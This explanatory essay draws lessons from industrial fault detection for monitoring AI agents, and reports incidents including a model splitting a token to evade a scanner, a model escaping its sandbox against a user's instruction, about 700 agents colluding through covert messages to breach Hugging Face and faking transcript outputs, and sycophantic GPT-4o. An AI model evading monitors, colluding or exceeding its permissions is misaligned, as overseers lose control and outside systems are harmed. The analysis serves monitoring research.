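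In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), conventional software finds the fault and passes its name to a language model. The model also receives a map of the plant's equipment, operating states and limits. One agent chooses a safe state to aim for, and another chooses the valves, pumps or setpoints to change. A simulator runs the plan, and fixed checks approve it or send it back for revision. If the agents find no acceptable plan within the set limit, a conventional safety system takes over.

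The team tested two small, cheap models on a simulated set of mixing tanks and a simulated chemical reactor, with ten runs for each fault:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini succeeded | GPT-4o-mini succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
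| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10 | 4 |

In total, the newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, succeeded in 78 of its 80 runs, and the older model succeeded in 64 of its 80. Vyas and colleagues claim at one point that GPT-4.1-mini had complete success in every scenario, but it failed twice with the fouled reactor.

The older model's mistakes were plausible. With the weakened pump, it switched on all the equipment it needed but often added the main pump too. With the faulty sensor, it chose a bypass although the normal route still worked. Repeated feedback corrected some errors but never led to success in a run with the stuck cooling valve. Larger or newer models might do better, but none of these figures measures how well a language model notices a coupled deviation, because every run began after other software had identified the fault.

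Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations also leave out sensor noise, worn equipment and other behaviour of a real plant. Their safety check can test a plan only against faults that somebody has already modelled. If the detector misidentified a fault, an action that was safe for the assumed fault but dangerous for the real one could pass the safety check. Average recovery times of 33 seconds for the tanks and 52 seconds for the reactor would suit many slow processes but not a fast one.

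*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents for controlling a laboratory-scale line that moves a continuous sheet between rollers. Tension and speed on such a line strongly affect each other. The agents use records of control inputs and measured outputs to build a model of the line and propose controller settings. A change reaches the equipment only if, in simulation, it stays within limits, improves performance and tolerates modelling errors. The system reduced the typical tension error by 55.7 per cent and the speed error by 82.4 per cent.

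These results are about control, so they don't show that the agents can detect faults. Better control could make some faults harder to see. If a roller's bearing wears and the improved controller holds the tension steady, the wear shows up in the motor torque instead, just as the tank's leak showed up in the inflow. Someone would have to compare torque with speed and tension to find the wear.

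## What carries over to the monitoring of AI systems

An AI agent can take thousands of actions in one task, such as reading files, running commands and sending requests. A monitor, the person or program that checks an AI system for misbehaviour or faults, can check each action separately, much as an ordinary alarm monitors one gauge. It can also check the trajectory, the whole sequence of actions in the task. A monitor that checks only single actions can miss a deviation that is visible only across several of them. A developer can miss deviations in the same way by checking one quality score at a time, or one agent at a time when hundreds are running.

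### Twenty weak signs

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation points to misbehaviour. It is the probability of the observation if the agent is misbehaving, divided by its probability if the agent is not. Suppose a monitor flags any action with a ratio of 10 or more, and an agent takes 20 actions that are each 1.3 times likelier under misbehaviour. None of them comes near the threshold. If the actions are independent, however, their ratios multiply:

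1.3²⁰ ≈ 190

Nine such actions are enough to raise the ratio above 10. If one trajectory in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, a ratio of 190 raises the probability of misbehaviour to about 16 per cent, which justifies a closer look but not the conclusion that misbehaviour occurred.

The multiplication is easy to misuse. If the 20 actions are really five decisions, each followed by three routine steps that add no evidence, the combined ratio is only 1.3⁵, or 3.7. The monitor also has to count the actions that suggest normal behaviour. Suppose mildly suspicious steps make up 26 per cent of a misbehaving agent's work and 20 per cent of an ordinary agent's, which gives the ratio of 1.3. Each remaining step then has a ratio of 0.74/0.80, or 0.925. For a trajectory of 100 steps, 20 of them suspicious, the combined ratio is 0.37, which is mild evidence against misbehaviour. A monitor that counted only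 the 20 suspicious steps would report 190.

Each action in this example carries a little evidence. In the closest equivalent of a coupled deviation, it carries none, as in these invented figures:

| What the agent does | Ordinary trajectories | Misbehaving trajectories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a file of passwords | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Uploads data to an outside address | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Does both | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |

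No threshold on single actions can separate the two groups. A stricter threshold also flags more innocent trajectories as tasks get longer. If a check wrongly flags one action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag 63 per cent of innocent trajectories that contain 1,000 actions.

### A login token in two pieces

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and joined them again when its program ran, so the complete token never appeared as one string for the scanner to find.

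OpenAI presents this as a case in which each step can look acceptable while the sequence does not. It is an imperfect example, because the model wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was bypassing the scanner. A monitor that read one of those comments could have raised the alarm without seeing the rest of the trajectory.

Another of the company's examples fits better. A user told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and submitted the results to GitHub. Programmers routinely submit code there, so a monitor would need to compare the submission with the user's instruction to detect the problem.

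After these incidents, OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity.

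This supports monitoring trajectories, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay. Testing on known bad cases also can't measure how often the monitor interrupts honest work. It must have done so sometimes, because OpenAI has been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out first. A simple rule about dangerous commands could have caught it. A trajectory monitor therefore needs single-action checks as well, just as a plant that uses T² still needs a maximum pressure alarm.

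### Favourable scores for GPT-4o

Metrics can mislead developers in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

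Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

The favourable readings were probably less independent than they looked. The update trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also count among their measures, so a model that learned to flatter could do better in both training and the tests. The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw, since it took its signal from the command it was supposed to confirm. The testers, who disagreed with the favourable readings, offered a different kind of evidence.

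Combining all these readings still would not have identified the fault. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, and the testers were more concerned about tone and style. Their unease could have justified a delay, but someone would then have had to work out what was wrong.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over testers' concerns even when the A/B results look good. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had no comparable rule for unequal pressures. How often this rule would hold back a good update depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and one bad release isn't enough to estimate that.

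### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

The next case calls for separating evidence rather than combining it. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.
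- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, some models occasionally produced stray characters, such as Thai script in an English answer, or obvious errors in code.
- **Dropped words.** In late August, new code exposed a compiler fault that could make a model discard the likeliest next word. Whether this happened depended on details such as how many requests the server processed together.

No single cause explained all the complaints about Claude. The symptoms differed between models and hardware, so the reports together looked like random variation. The crew at Three Mile Island had also faced two faults at once.

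Averages made the first fault harder to see. Suppose answers to misrouted requests scored 10 points lower on a 100-point test. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the average would fall by 0.08 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so a few people could get consistently poor answers while most noticed nothing.

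Masking also delayed the diagnosis in two ways. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which helps explain why the evaluations missed the problem. A temporary fix from December 2024 also hid the compiler fault until August, when engineers removed the fix because they believed they had corrected the underlying cause.

Anthropic aims for the same quality on all its hardware. The difference in answer quality between two groups of servers given the same questions should therefore be close to zero, and engineers could treat it much like a residual. The company has developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and plans to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. The postmortem does not report detection or false-alarm rates for either.

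### One agent or many: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved across many attempts. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. Some agents discovered they could leave messages there in folder names. They used these messages to look for ways to cheat, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

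METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Some of the evidence was in single transcripts, and some appeared only when investigators compared them:

| In one agent's transcript | Across several agents |
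|---|---|
| The agent finds messages on the package server and replies | About 1,200 agents use the same channel |
| The agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them | Others can use them in the attack |
| The agent accepts a job from another agent | One coordinator sends roughly a tenth of all assignments while it is active |
| The agent's run breaks during a risky experiment | The group gains information about how to cheat |

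The left-hand column already contained many reasons to intervene. One agent described the board in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents". OpenAI's customer products offer a second model that reviews certain actions before they run, but these tests did not use it. OpenAI later tried that reviewer on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

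An interested party conducted these preliminary tests only on runs already known to be bad, so they provide no false-alarm rate. They are still evidence against a close parallel with coupled deviations, because the main gap was that effective monitors weren't running. Similarly, nobody at Three Mile Island was watching the drain tank gauges behind the panel.

Comparing agents still mattered for judging how serious the attack was. METR had to trace messages from writers to readers to reconstruct the joint projects. Stopping one agent would have left its messages and any credentials it had posted available to the others.

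Counting all incidents together could also have misled the developers by hiding a rise in the serious ones. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. It found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat during training, while the rate of more serious exchanges, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

### Warnings that reached different people

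OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance does not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool detects network scanning; responders trace it to agents using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue |
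| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic; responders find that agents have gained administrator access | Staff rebuild the server; cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detects unusual account activity | Staff stop the evaluation and find the link with Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the June decision. The June responders had already combined the readings by connecting the scanning with the message board. However, OpenAI acknowledges in its incident timeline that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or see why it mattered. They treated the outage as a compromised server and repaired it, and agents were exchanging messages through the new server by 8 July. The shift handover at Texas City failed to pass on information in much the same way.

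In hindsight, the four rows look like an obvious series. To judge the June decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled and how many of those were harmless.

### AI reviewers of AI transcripts

The investigation is also evidence of how well people and programs can review agents at this scale. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The investigators couldn't read that much, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked samples by hand.

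METR lists several errors that its team didn't catch for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A search for faked command outputs found them in 96 transcripts but missed some made by the agent that had started the message board. Results also depended on how the search criteria were worded. A narrow search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50 per cent.

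The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One described a malicious, innocently labelled code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent check the episode, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the concern. Two reviewers that run on the same model can share a bias, much like two sensors on one vane, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have detected them.

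These examples do not establish an error rate. METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

### Where the parallel fails

The material balance holds for a tank whatever breaks, but no comparable law connects an AI agent's honesty with the commands it runs or the ratings it gets. Computer systems do have bookkeeping rules that can partly substitute for one. For example, the administrator accounts on a server should match the list that staff created. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, so a regular comparison might have exposed some of them earlier. But while a leak can't change how much water went into a tank, an agent with administrator access may be able to change both the accounts and the list.

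Normal behaviour also changes with each model. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of the sandbox, while the long-horizon model often kept trying. A monitor trained on the older models would have had no examples of an agent searching for an hour for a way out. Newer data might not help either, because agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Software trained on June's runs could have learned to treat those messages as normal, just as a detector trained on data from a leaking plant does not flag the leak.

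The largest difference is that an AI system, unlike a relief valve, may respond to the monitor. OpenAI's model split its token because a scanner had blocked it. In the ExploitGym tests, agents developed a way to make a transcript record one command while a different one ran. They did this to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 7 per cent of METR's transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked this way, but all the cases METR found were small tests and the preparations remained visible.

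An agent that adapts like this would undermine the calculation based on the 20 weak signs. With the figures used earlier, 68 harmless steps with a ratio of 0.925 each would cancel a combined ratio of 190. A leak, unlike such an agent, doesn't add misleading readings to bring T² back under its limit. It is somewhat reassuring that the agents METR studied showed little tendency to alter their written reasoning, and that the tampering METR saw was aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, though later models may not behave the same way.

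People who monitor AI have some advantages over control-room researchers. They can often record nearly every action, read the agent's reasoning, and replay a situation with a different monitor. Control-room researchers had to infer what an operator was thinking from eye movements and interviews.

### Which lessons AI developers have tested

Developers have tried a few of the lessons from control rooms on AI systems. Judged by these incidents, others still depend on the analogy:

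| Lesson | Evidence from AI systems | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole sequence | OpenAI's replay of earlier misbehaviour | Small developer test, no rates |
| Keep checks on single actions | OpenAI's reviewer, run on transcripts from the attack | Preliminary developer test, known bad runs only |
| Compare systems that should agree | Anthropic's new evaluations | In use, no rates |
| Count indicators with a shared source only once | User ratings of GPT-4o; METR's analysis agents | Fits the cases, not an experiment |
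| Decide in advance what stops the work | OpenAI's new rules for releases and alerts | Adopted, not yet shown to work |
| Expect people to check reliable automation less often | None in these incidents | Analogy with engine-gauge experiments |
| Display related readings together | None in these incidents | Analogy with plant displays |

Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff who are paged about a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the June decision, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

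Whether staff can follow the rule will depend heavily on how often the monitor raises false alarms. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one agent in 100, 20,000 agents would produce 200 false alerts. Staff would need 100 hours to investigate this alarm flood at half an hour per alert.
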